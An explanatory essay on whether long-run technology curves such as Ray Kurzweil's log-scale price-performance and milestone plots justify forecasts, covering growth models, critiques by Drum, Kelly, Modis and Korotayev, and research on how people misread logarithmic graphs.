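# Are long-run technology growth curves, such as Kurzweil's log-scale plots, reliable grounds for forecasting future capabilities?

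## What are long-run technology curves, and what has Kurzweil inferred from them?

A long-run technology curve plots technological progress over decades, centuries or longer, usually on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. Engineers and economists draw such curves for the price of solar panels, the speed of computers and the cost of sequencing a genome. Forecasters extend the curve past the last data point to predict what the technology will cost or do at a later date.

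The best-known long-run technology curves come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and later joined Google. Since the late 1990s he has predicted that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and since 2005 that a transformation he calls the Singularity will follow around 2045. Some of his curves track measurable quantities, especially how much computation a dollar buys. The rest track the spacing of milestones, which are events that an author counts as major steps in evolution or technology.

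### The shapes of growth

Arguments about these curves turn on which kind of growth they display.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. If a quantity starts at a and doubles every d years, its value after t years is y = a × 2^(t/d). If a = 1 and d = 10, the values every ten years are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On a semi-log plot, which has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary time axis, every doubling adds the same height, so the points fall on a straight line.

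In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest version is y = C/(T − t), where T is that date. If C = 100 and T = 100, the quantity is 1 in year 0, 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75, 8 in year 87.5 and 16 in year 93.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before year 100. This series curves upward on a semi-log plot. It is a straight line on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic, if the horizontal axis measures the time left until T.

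Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling K. Its formula is y = K/(1 + b × 2^(−t/d)). With K = 100, b = 99 and d = 10, readings taken once a decade are roughly 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. Neither kind of plot makes the whole curve straight, but the early part looks straight on a semi-log plot, and an observer could hardly tell the first few readings from exponential growth.

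Kurzweil often claims a further form of growth, the double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. An example is the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, which consists of powers of 2 whose exponent doubles at each step. A double exponential curves upward on a semi-log plot, as a hyperbola does, but it stays finite at every date.

### Computing power per dollar

The measured curves grew out of Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical integrated circuit had roughly doubled every year, and guessed that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. His Intel colleague David House later gave the often-quoted figure of eighteen months, which refers to chip performance.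 None of these rates follows from a law of physics. Chipmakers planned around them and published shared roadmaps of what each generation of chips had to deliver, which is partly why some in the industry regarded the law as a target for engineers to meet.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The horizontal axis shows the calendar year on a linear scale. The vertical axis is logarithmic and shows price-performance, the number of instructions per second that $1,000 buys in constant dollars. Price-performance reflects improvements that a transistor count misses, such as pipelining, in which a processor begins one instruction before it has finished the last. It also covers machines without transistors, so the record goes back further than a record of transistor counts.

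Kurzweil's plot covers five types of hardware: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of the Second World War, vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, machines built from separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls Moore's law the fifth paradigm because it describes only integrated circuits. By his estimate, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The points therefore curve upward on a log scale, which he interpreted as a double exponential.

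The data in the 2005 version of the chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations per Second per $1,000, Logarithmic Plot*, come from a mix of web chronologies, computer magazines, histories of computing and data from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who has extended the plot, explains in *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) that each dot marks the best price-performance of its day. The typical machine of any given year therefore lies below the curve.

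Data from the economist William Nordhaus support the size of the rise Kurzweil describes, but give less support to its shape. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that performance per constant dollar had improved by a factor of 1 trillion to 5 trillion since 1900. He found perhaps a tenfold gain in the whole century before the Second World War, then a sharp acceleration, with growth averaging 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or a doubling about every nineteen months. Kurzweil's three-year doubling from 1910 to 1950 would have multiplied performance some 10,000 times, more than Nordhaus's averages suggest even with the fast 1940s included. Nordhaus's figures look more like near-stagnation followed by fast exponential growth than the century of smoothly rising growth rates that Kurzweil describes.

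Kurzweil drew similar charts for computer memory, magnetic storage, communications, DNA sequencing and the number of computers on the Internet. All of them have the advantage that someone could, at least in principle, go back and measure the quantity again.

### The "Countdown to Singularity"

The milestone plots lack that virtue. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) includes a graph titled "Countdown to Singularity", which shows about two dozen events from the origin of life to the personal computer. Both axes are in years and logarithmic. The horizontal axis shows time before the present, from ten billion years ago on the left to the recent past on the right, and the vertical axis shows the time to the next event. The origin of life is at the upper left, because two billion years passed before the next event, complex cells. The personal computer is at the lower right, because the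 World Wide Web followed it after fourteen years. The events in between include the Cambrian explosion (the burst of new animal body plans about half a billion years ago), the first mammals, upright walking, agriculture, writing, the printing press and the industrial revolution. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down to the right.

Both coordinates of every point come from the same list of dates. The vertical position is the gap between one date and the next, so the graph does not measure how large or important any advance was. The graph's shape therefore depends on which events are listed. Kurzweil anticipated this objection and argued that the line does not depend on his own selection. He overlaid fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the same slope appeared with more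 scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis had also merged such lists into 28 "canonical milestones", and these too fall near a line. Whether the agreement is evidence about history or about how people compile lists is disputed.

Even if we accept the list of milestones, the straight line on Kurzweil's log-log plot indicates a hyperbolic pattern rather than an exponential one. Suppose that milestones occurred 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gap after each milestone is half the time between that milestone and the present, and a log-log plot turns this fixed proportion into a straight line. Such a series is hyperbolic because its gaps approach zero as it nears a definite date. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) makes this point against Kurzweil, who describes the milestone pattern as exponential. An exponential pattern would look straight if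 only the vertical axis were logarithmic, but it would bend on the log-log plot. Kurzweil also plotted the milestones against an ordinary time axis, where nearly all of human history appears as a near-vertical drop at the right-hand edge.

By Kurzweil's own account, a forecaster can do very little with the line on a milestone graph. After the journalist Kevin Drum extended it beyond the present, and the writer Kevin Kelly cited the result, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that only a straight line on a semi-log plot may be extended, and then only if new technologies are available to sustain it. He used the milestone graphs to show that acceleration had occurred and that technological evolution continued from biological evolution without a break. The dates in his forecasts must therefore rest on the measured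 curves.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects the measured curves to continue because of a theory of progress he calls the law of accelerating returns. In the 2001 essay, he applied it to every "evolutionary process", a term that covers both biological evolution and technology. He claimed that the rate of progress of such a process increases exponentially over time, and so do its "returns", such as speed or cost-effectiveness.

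The mechanism begins with feedback, as each stage produces more capable methods that help create the next. Computer design is the standard example. In a statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil recalled that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas they now use computers that work out many details of the next generation automatically. In a second feedback loop, people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the growth rate itself.

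In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve and eventually exhausts its potential. A different technology then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He expected the shrinking of flat transistor circuits to end no later than 2019, and proposed circuits built in three dimensions, possibly from carbon nanotubes, as the sixth paradigm. He was aware of the usual objection that a species in a new habitat multiplies exponentially only until food and space run out, as rabbits did in Australia. He answered that an evolutionary process draws on resources with no comparable limit, namely its own accumulating order and the variety of its surroundings. His models implied that the physical limits of matter and energy would not stop the growth during this century.

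An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts the feedback into equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so that dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), an ordinary exponential. He then lets N, the resources that society devotes to computing, grow exponentially as well, with N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV. The solution becomes

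W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)],

which is a double exponential. (The solution printed in the 2001 essay reduces to a constant raised to the power t², which accelerates more slowly. The 2005 version repairs this.)

Knowledge grows exponentially in Kurzweil's equations because he assumes that the amount added at any moment is exactly proportional to the current level. This is the case a = 1 in the more general equation dW/dt = W^a, where W is knowledge. If a is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, a case Kurzweil works through and rejects because matter and energy are finite. If a is less than 1, as one would expect if each new idea is harder to find than the last, growth is slower than exponential. The derivation gives no reason to choose a = 1, and Kurzweil appeals to the historical data to justify it, so the model is not independent support for extending the data.

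He also applied the law to progress as a whole. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of technical approach, doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years, while a continuously rising rate gives about 15,000. The difference hardly matters, because overall progress has no unit of measurement comparable to calculations per second for computing.

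### What the 2024 book changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 and still puts the Singularity around 2045. To pass the test, the machine must converse in text so well that human judges cannot tell it from a person. He now stresses that "Singularity" is a metaphor, borrowed from physics, for a change too radical for present-day intelligence to comprehend, and that no rate of change will become infinite. His Singularity therefore differs from the singularity of a fitted hyperbola, which is the date at which the curve goes to infinity.

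Kurzweil now states the law more narrowly. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology and to any true evolutionary process. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he applies it to information technologies, which he says become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. His central chart now runs from 1939 to 2023, shows the best computations per second per constant 2023 dollar, and omits electromechanical machines to make the rest easier to compare. In an interview for Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave the first value as 0.000007 and the last as 135 billion. These values imply an increase of about 19 quadrillion times, though he said 75 quadrillion. An increase of 19 quadrillion times means one doubling every nineteen months on average, which is close to Nordhaus's rate of 55% a year.

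Kurzweil now describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, rather than a double exponential. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book appeared, and he gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months. In 2005 he put it at one year, which would have produced a gain of roughly 260,000 times over the same eighteen years or so. By his own figures, price-performance kept growing rapidly and exponentially, but the growth rate stopped rising and fell somewhat. Jurvetson, writing in 2023, still reported a doubling every year for the previous 35 years, so people who work from versions of the same chart disagree about its recent slope.

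### From curves to forecasts

Kurzweil's forecasts need three separate inferences, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One of Kurzweil's inferences is that a measured trend will continue. In his 2001 essay, he argued that once the growth of computing is seen as one instance of a general law, "we can confidently predict its continuation". Computing has moved from one type of hardware to the next several times without a lasting break in growth, which is some evidence for his view. But these are only a few cases from one industry, and each future transition requires a successor technology to be ready in time.

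Kurzweil also infers that progress as a whole accelerates, not just progress in computing. He supports this claim with the milestone plots and the variety of his measured series. A reader could accept every point on the price-performance chart and still doubt the claim, since computation can be cheap while progress in, say, transport or housing is slow.

Finally, Kurzweil infers that capabilities follow hardware, so the date when enough computing power becomes cheap is also, with some allowance, the date when machines can do what it makes possible. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one human brain. His curve then gave 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that much computation, and 2049 as the year when it would buy the equivalent of all human brains together.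 AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasts, concludes that the date of 2045 rests largely on extrapolated hardware and a guess about how much computation would be enough to disrupt society. Kurzweil himself told Science Friday that he had used the price-performance chart for most of his predictions.

Kurzweil has never held that hardware alone is enough. In the 2001 essay he calls it a "necessary but not sufficient" condition, and proposes to obtain the software by reverse-engineering the brain with scanners that would themselves improve exponentially. In the 2024 book he adds a historical example. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units), told him in 1964 that adding many layers would overcome the network's failures. The idea became practical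 only in the 2010s, after computation had become billions of times cheaper. In this case the main idea for the software came first, and inadequate hardware delayed its use.

Kurzweil also points out that his dates are not very sensitive to his estimate of the brain's calculations per second. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, ten more doublings would cover it, adding ten years at one doubling a year or a little over thirteen at one every sixteen months. The forecast can therefore tolerate a large error in the hardware estimate, but it could still be wrong if matching the brain also requires something that more calculations per second do not supply.

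## What does a logarithmic scale show, and what does it hide?

Kurzweil's price-performance series increases by a factor of about 19 quadrillion between 1939 and 2023. On a linear axis 10 cm high, with the 2023 value at the top, every machine with less than a hundredth of that value would lie in the lowest millimetre. At one doubling every nineteen months, that covers everything built before about 2012, so seven decades of computing would look like a flat line. A logarithmic axis gives each power of ten the same height, which makes the gains of the 1940s as visible as those of the 2010s.

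### Equal ratios, equal distances

Equal ratios take up equal distances on a log axis, which is why steady growth gives a straight line. If a quantity starts at a and grows by a fraction g each year, then

log y = log a + t × log(1 + g),

so the slope depends only on the growth rate. If growth slows, the line bends down, and if growth speeds up, it bends up. On a linear axis, steady growth and accelerating growth both sweep upward, and it is hard to tell them apart by eye.

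The log axis also makes it easier to compare series of very different sizes, because quantities that grow at the same rate run parallel. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with COVID-19 cases in Italy and the United Kingdom. The early British outbreak looks almost flat on a linear axis tall enough for Italy's, but on a log axis the two trajectories are clearly similar.

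The economist Irving Fisher campaigned for logarithmic graphs in 1917. "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads," he wrote of the log scale. *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) quotes this line. Fisher was too optimistic, partly because the scale's geometry can mislead.

### What half a centimetre can hold

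A logarithmic scale can make large forecasting errors look small. A long-run computing chart in a book might fit roughly ten powers of ten on a 10 cm axis, so each centimetre represents a factor of ten. On that chart, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three, enough to ruin most budgets, is off by only about 0.48 cm (log₁₀ 3). A dot 2 mm wide covers a factor of about 1.6.

A logarithmic scale also makes differences in growth rate look small. Over twenty years, growth of 40% a year multiplies a quantity by 837, and growth of 50% multiplies it by 3,325, about four times as much. On a plot where each factor of ten takes up 1 cm, the two lines end only 0.6 cm apart. If the twenty years span 10 cm of the horizontal axis, the lines differ in angle by about three degrees.

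How much this matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know. For a quantity growing at 50% a year, a threefold error in level shifts the date at which it reaches a target by 2.7 years. Kurzweil relies on this when he argues that a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing requirements would change his dates only slightly. For a technology that improves by 7% a year, the same threefold error shifts the date by sixteen years. An error in the slope is worse because it compounds. The difference between 40% and 50% annual growth produces a fourfold gap after twenty years and a nearly sixteenfold gap after forty.

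A wide range of values also flatters the usual measure of fit. R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the points around the line) / (total variance of the points).

Widening the range of the data raises the total variance without changing the scatter around the trend line, so R² rises even though the line is no more accurate. Suppose that points are spread evenly along a straight line on a log scale, and that a typical point misses the line by a factor of three. R² is about 0.97 if the data span ten orders of magnitude, about 0.59 if they span two, and about 0.27 if they span one. Shocks that accumulate from year to year can raise R² further, even where there is no steady trend.

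A high R² also does not show that the trend is a straight line on a log scale. Suppose a quantity's growth rate starts at zero and rises steadily for a century, and the quantity grows ten-billion-fold. Its logarithm follows a parabola, but the best straight-line fit still has an R² of 0.94. By the end of the century, the quantity is about 46 times higher than the line predicts, and its curve on the log scale is twice as steep as the line. A straight-line fit could therefore have a high R² under either Kurzweil's earlier claim of a double exponential or his later description of a roughly straight line. To choose between them, one has to look at where the data fall above and below the fitted line.

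People make a similar mistake when they judge a graph by eye. The cognitive psychologist Stanislas Dehaene (2025), in *La perception des graphiques*, describes a 1982 experiment in which William Cleveland, Persi Diaconis and Robert McGill asked people to judge how strongly two variables in a scatterplot were related. With the correlation held at 0.8, the relation looked stronger when the axes covered a wider range and the points filled a smaller part of the frame. In much the same way, an axis that spans ten powers of ten makes the points in a technology series look closer to the trend.

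### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate, so it has no point where slow growth turns explosive. Writers on technology often speak of such a point as the "knee" of the curve, but the apparent knee on a linear plot comes from the choice of axes.

On a linear chart, the same exponential growth can appear to have its "knee" at different dates, depending on the range of the axes. For example, a quantity that doubles every ten years can be plotted on a square chart from 1900 to 2000, with the value for 2000 at the top. If the knee is the point where the curve reaches an angle of 45 degrees, it falls in 1972. On a chart of the same size that covers 1950 to 2050, again with the final value at the top, the knee falls in 2022. If the chart keeps its original size and dates but the vertical axis stops at a sixteenth of the value for 2000, the knee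 falls in 1932 and the curve runs off the top in 1960.

Jurvetson, who later extended Kurzweil's computing chart, made this point in a remark quoted in the blog post *Singularity is near* (2005). He observed that for almost any issue, the knee seems to have occurred in the recent past. Anyone who plots the curve again five years later will find that the knee has also moved forward five years. A commenter on the post defended Kurzweil by saying that he meant the knees of his own graphs, whose scales he had chosen. That is a fair reading, but it means the knee's position depends on how the graph is drawn.

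Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the "knee" of a growth curve a firmer definition by assuming that the curve is really an S-curve. He places the knee roughly where the S-curve begins to fall away from the exponential it first resembled. At that point, the growth still to come is only about ten times the growth already achieved. The knee then marks the approach of a ceiling, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the term.

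### Kelly, Drum and Kurzweil

The same illusion lay behind an argument over the "Countdown to Singularity" graph, which plots the gap between milestones against time before the present, both on log scales. Kevin Drum, who started the argument, called the basic hardware and software trends "pretty indisputable" in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* and agreed that intelligent machines were coming. But he complained that the graph stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and concluded that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. He asked why, in that case, the Singularity was forty years away rather than imminent.

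Drum's figure of a week depends on where he ended the line. On Kurzweil's line, the gap to the next milestone is roughly half the time before the present, so ending the line a year ago gives a gap of months, and ending it yesterday gives a gap of hours. The axis never reaches the present, because its marks go from one year ago to a tenth of a year ago, then a hundredth, and so on.

Kevin Kelly turned Drum's observation into a general objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. This can't be strictly true of a series that converges on one fixed date, but it is very nearly true in practice. Take milestones 16,000, 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years before 2000. The gap between each milestone and the next is exactly half the time remaining until 2000.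 If the time remaining is measured to 1800 instead, the proportion rises from 0.51 for the oldest milestone to 0.83 for the last gap complete by then. On a log-log plot with a centimetre to each power of ten, that rise bends the line by only about two millimetres, so an observer in 1800 could easily miss it and conclude that history was converging on 1800.

Kelly added that switching to a linear chart does not help, because an exponential looks nearly vertical at whatever date the chart ends. He illustrated this with drawings by Philip Winston, in which adding another decade of growth flattens the part that had looked vertical. Kelly, like Kurzweil, called the log-log line exponential when it is hyperbolic, but his point about the moving end date still holds. When he reposted the essay twenty years later, he still called the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion".

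Kurzweil replied to Drum by email and to Kelly in 2006. He called Drum's extension invalid and pointed out that a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He referred Drum instead to his chart of how many years inventions from the telephone to the cell phone took to reach mass use, which has an ordinary time axis. He explained to Kelly that his use of "singularity" was based on the image of a black hole's event horizon, a boundary that is hard to see past.

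Kurzweil also agreed with Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that its consequences differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million and transformed ordinary life. Both increases were three doublings and have the same shape on a log plot.

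Kurzweil here gives up the milestone graph as a way to date the Singularity, and he also concedes that the shape of an exponential curve makes no point on it special. If 2045 is special, it must be because computing will have reached some level that matters by then, and evidence about which levels matter has to come from outside the curve. Kelly's objection does not rule out such a level. A steadily rising river can flood a town when it tops the levee, even though a graph of the water level would show nothing unusual at that moment.

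Drum and Kelly also don't refute the case for extending the semi-log price-performance chart. Drum accepted that case, and Kelly's argument is about how such charts look near their right-hand edge, not whether the growth will continue.

Drum's question is harder to dismiss. A log axis of time before the present cannot show the future, but the pattern can also be written as a formula in which each gap between milestones is half the time left until some date T. Anyone can extend that formula, with or without a graph, until the gaps reach zero at T. Forecasters regularly extend straight lines on other log-log plots, such as those of cost against cumulative production. If milestones had followed the formula with T close to 2005, they should have been arriving in very rapid succession by then. They were not, so either the pattern had ended, T was later, or the list of milestones had never measured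 the pace of history, and we can't tell from Kurzweil's rule about axes which explanation is right.

### How people read growth curves

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people extend exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years and asked for its value five years later. Continuing the exponential gives about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir's (2022) summary, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

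Participants did seem to multiply, but by far too small a number. For a series y = e^(bx), the correct yearly multiplier is e^b. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that the 1975 answers fit a multiplier of αe^(βb), where α varied from person to person and β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. In the pollution example b is 1, so the correct multiplier is 2.72. If α is 1, someone who sees the numbers multiplies by 1.22 a year and arrives at about 400, while someone who sees the graph multiplies by 1.04 and arrives at about 180. A later experiment in the series, reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, found that extra data points did not help.

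Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 study as a case of flawed research that gained influence through repeated citation. The study's scoring is also a problem for anyone interested in forecasting. It would have counted a participant who expected pollution growth to slow as biased, even though five numbers do not prove that growth will stay exponential.

Growth is easier to grasp when it is shown as falling numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students declining series, and about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. In a second experiment, 27 students looked at pairs of curves and judged which would reach the edge of the graph first. One curve in each pair started slowly and steepened, while the other started steeply and levelled off. Both would have reached the edge at the same time, but 67% of the judgements favoured the curve that started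 steeply. Technology forecasters can often plot the same progress as either falling cost or rising performance per dollar. On linear axes, progress probably looks faster when plotted as falling cost.

In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends, varying the scale, the amount of noise in the data, and whether people answered by pointing or with a number. People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponentials, apparently because they sometimes mistook them for quadratic curves, which rise more slowly in the long run. The error was smaller on a log scale, among people with more mathematical knowledge, and when the graph showed a clean curve instead of scattered points. Dehaene recommends drawing the best-fitting exponential over the data. This is good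 advice if the process is known to be exponential, but on a chart meant to establish that, the line can lead readers to assume the conclusion.

Hutzler and colleagues also found an advantage for log scales. They briefed 122 volunteers on how log scales work, showed them twenty days of a hypothetical epidemic, and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Estimates from log graphs were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day, and did not depend on whether the axis stopped at 1,000 cases or 10,000. Linear graphs led to the largest underestimates when the axis ran to 10,000, which made the early growth look small.

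The best-known result on the other side is in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020). In April 2020, Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's cumulative COVID-19 deaths. Half saw a log scale and half saw a linear one. In the linear group, 84% correctly identified in which of two successive weeks deaths had risen more, compared with 41% of the log group, though both groups were about equally confident. The log group predicted more deaths but was less worried about the health crisis. A Canadian study that Romano and colleagues cite found that the scale had no effect on its respondents, so it is less certain that log scales change attitudes than that they make graphs harder to read.

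In *Is my visualization better than yours*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that the studies disagreed because they had set different tasks. They gave 95 students a graph of invented case numbers for three countries, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked them to read values and make predictions.

| Task | Correct on linear scale | Correct on log scale |
|---|---|---|
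| Read the number of cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say whether the gap between two countries grew | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The typical error was to read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a log axis as 500, when it stands for about 300. Two slides of instruction raised the science students' score on that question from 35% to 89%, but raised the humanities students' score only from 50% to 58%. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which even professional ecologists read graphs more accurately on linear axes than on log ones.

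The log scale, then, makes the course of growth easier to see and the amounts harder to see. It can also lead people to forecast too much growth. When the students estimated future cases, those with the linear graph guessed too low and those with the log graph too high. In that experiment, as in Hutzler's, the researchers had decided in advance that rapid growth would continue, so people lost little accuracy by extending the line. Romano and colleagues used a real epidemic whose growth was already slowing, and asked people to predict the death toll one week ahead, which turned out to be 54,256. The linear group's average guess was 17% too high, and the log group's was 31% too high.

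## Can a list of milestones show that progress is accelerating?

The pattern in Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" did not end in a rush of milestones around 2005, possibly because such lists never measured the pace of history. To judge whether they do, we need to know how people compile them and how hard it is to get a straight line from a set of dates.

### Thirteen lists made into one

Much of what Kurzweil plotted goes back to a single study, Modis's (2002) *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which tried to measure how the complexity of the universe had grown since the Big Bang. Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice could be biased. He then gathered thirteen lists, one of them his own, containing 302 dates in total. The others included Carl Sagan's calendar, which compresses cosmic history into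 one year, a list from the American Museum of Natural History, another from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and 25 milestones from Paul Boyer, a biochemist and Nobel laureate.

Of the compilers, only Modis and Boyer set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The museum's list of twenty events ends with Columbus's voyage. The *Britannica* list has nothing between the advent of modern humans, 100,000 years ago, and an entry for the present. Sagan's final entry combines modern science, global culture, weapons of mass destruction and the first space probes. Modis added his own list partly because the others had so little on the twentieth century, and he acknowledged that the other twelve had influenced it. The recent milestones, on which any forecast depends, therefore come largely from Modis.

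Modis merged the lists by sorting their dates into buckets on a logarithmic scale, so that older buckets cover longer periods. He chose the buckets so that each caught one cluster of events, and he dated a "canonical" milestone by the peak of each cluster. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, the last two placed together in 1995.

A single ancient milestone can combine many developments. The one at 430 million years ago includes the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, the spread of plants onto land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. The century before 2000 has three milestones, one for modern physics, radio, cars and aeroplanes, one for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and one for the Internet.

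Kurzweil's overlay of fifteen lists reasonably answers the suspicion that one author chose events to suit a theory, but it does not remove a bias that all the authors share. The merged list is also not an independent check on the others. Modis (2024) says in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that Kurzweil's four milestone graphs are different presentations of the data behind the same 28 milestones.

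### Panov's list and Korotayev's formula

A better check is a list that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow at about the same time, without knowing of Modis's work. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Korotayev compared the two lists and found that the original Russian version of Panov's shares no sources with Modis's. The lists clearly agree in both name and date only on the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match.

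Korotayev then fitted a formula to both lists. He converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year, and searched for the end date that gave the best fit. For the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil had used, which leaves out the Big Bang, he obtained

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. R-squared was 0.999. By this formula, milestones came about once a millennium around AD 29 and once a century around 1829. For Panov's list, the constant was 1.886, the end date was 2027, and R-squared was again 0.999. Both series are hyperbolic, and an exponential curve fits them badly.

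Korotayev writes that he had many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, but that the fit persuaded him to take their lists seriously. He concludes that evolution on Earth has followed a simple law for four billion years. But he does not expect the rate of change to become infinite in 2029, because world population once followed a similar formula and stopped doing so in the early 1970s, decades before the date when that formula would become infinite. He reads 2029 as a turning point after which change will slow over the long term, and he thinks the slowing has already begun.

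### Why the points fall on a line

The argument for a law thus rests on the closeness of the fit, and a close fit is easier to get than it looks. Let x be the time from a milestone to the end date, and suppose that each milestone lies a fixed fraction r as far from the end date as the one before. The next milestone is then at rx, so

gap = x − rx = (1 − r)x

log(gap) = log(1 − r) + log x

rate = 1/gap = [1/(1 − r)]/x.

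On a log-log plot of gap against remaining time, the slope is one whatever the events are. Korotayev's constant is 1/(1 − r), so a value near 2 means that each milestone is about half as far from the end date as the one before. This conversion is approximate because the constant depends on which point in the gap the rate is assigned to. Korotayev uses the start. For r = ½, using the midpoint gives 1.5 instead of 2.

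Even so, not every list of events would produce this slope. US presidential elections, which come every four years, would give a flat line. A slope of one means that the gaps between entries grow in proportion to their distance from the end date, so each tenfold increase in distance covers about the same number of entries, roughly three in Modis's list. The plot cannot show whether this pattern comes from history or from the compiler's choice of events.

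The R-squared of 0.999 does not settle this either. In Modis's list, the gaps between milestones range from about a third of the time left until 2029 (from the first mammals to the first flowering plants) to three-quarters of it (from the first stone tools to *Homo sapiens*). A typical gap differs from the formula's prediction by about 20%. Because the gaps span eight powers of ten, from six billion years down to 45 years, a 20% difference barely lowers the R-squared. Even dates scattered at random along a logarithmic time axis of this length would give a slope near one and an R-squared of about 0.96.

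Modis's buckets help explain why his list does better than random dates. If the buckets are equally wide on a logarithmic scale and each yields one milestone, the milestones are almost evenly spaced on that scale, which makes r almost constant. Panov does not seem to have pooled dates in this way, so his equally good fit needs another explanation.

Korotayev's explanation is that Modis and Panov found the same law from different sources. But the differences between their lists also count against him. If evolution had a series of revolutions that anyone could count, two careful observers should find mostly the same ones. Modis and Panov found mostly different ones with the same spacing, as we would expect if the spacing came from a shared habit.

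What the events are makes no difference to the fit. In Modis's 2002 list, as Korotayev reproduces it, people learned techniques for starting fire 19,200 years ago and invented agriculture 11,000 years ago. In other versions, the two events are swapped. Korotayev suspects a misprint, but the graph is the same either way.

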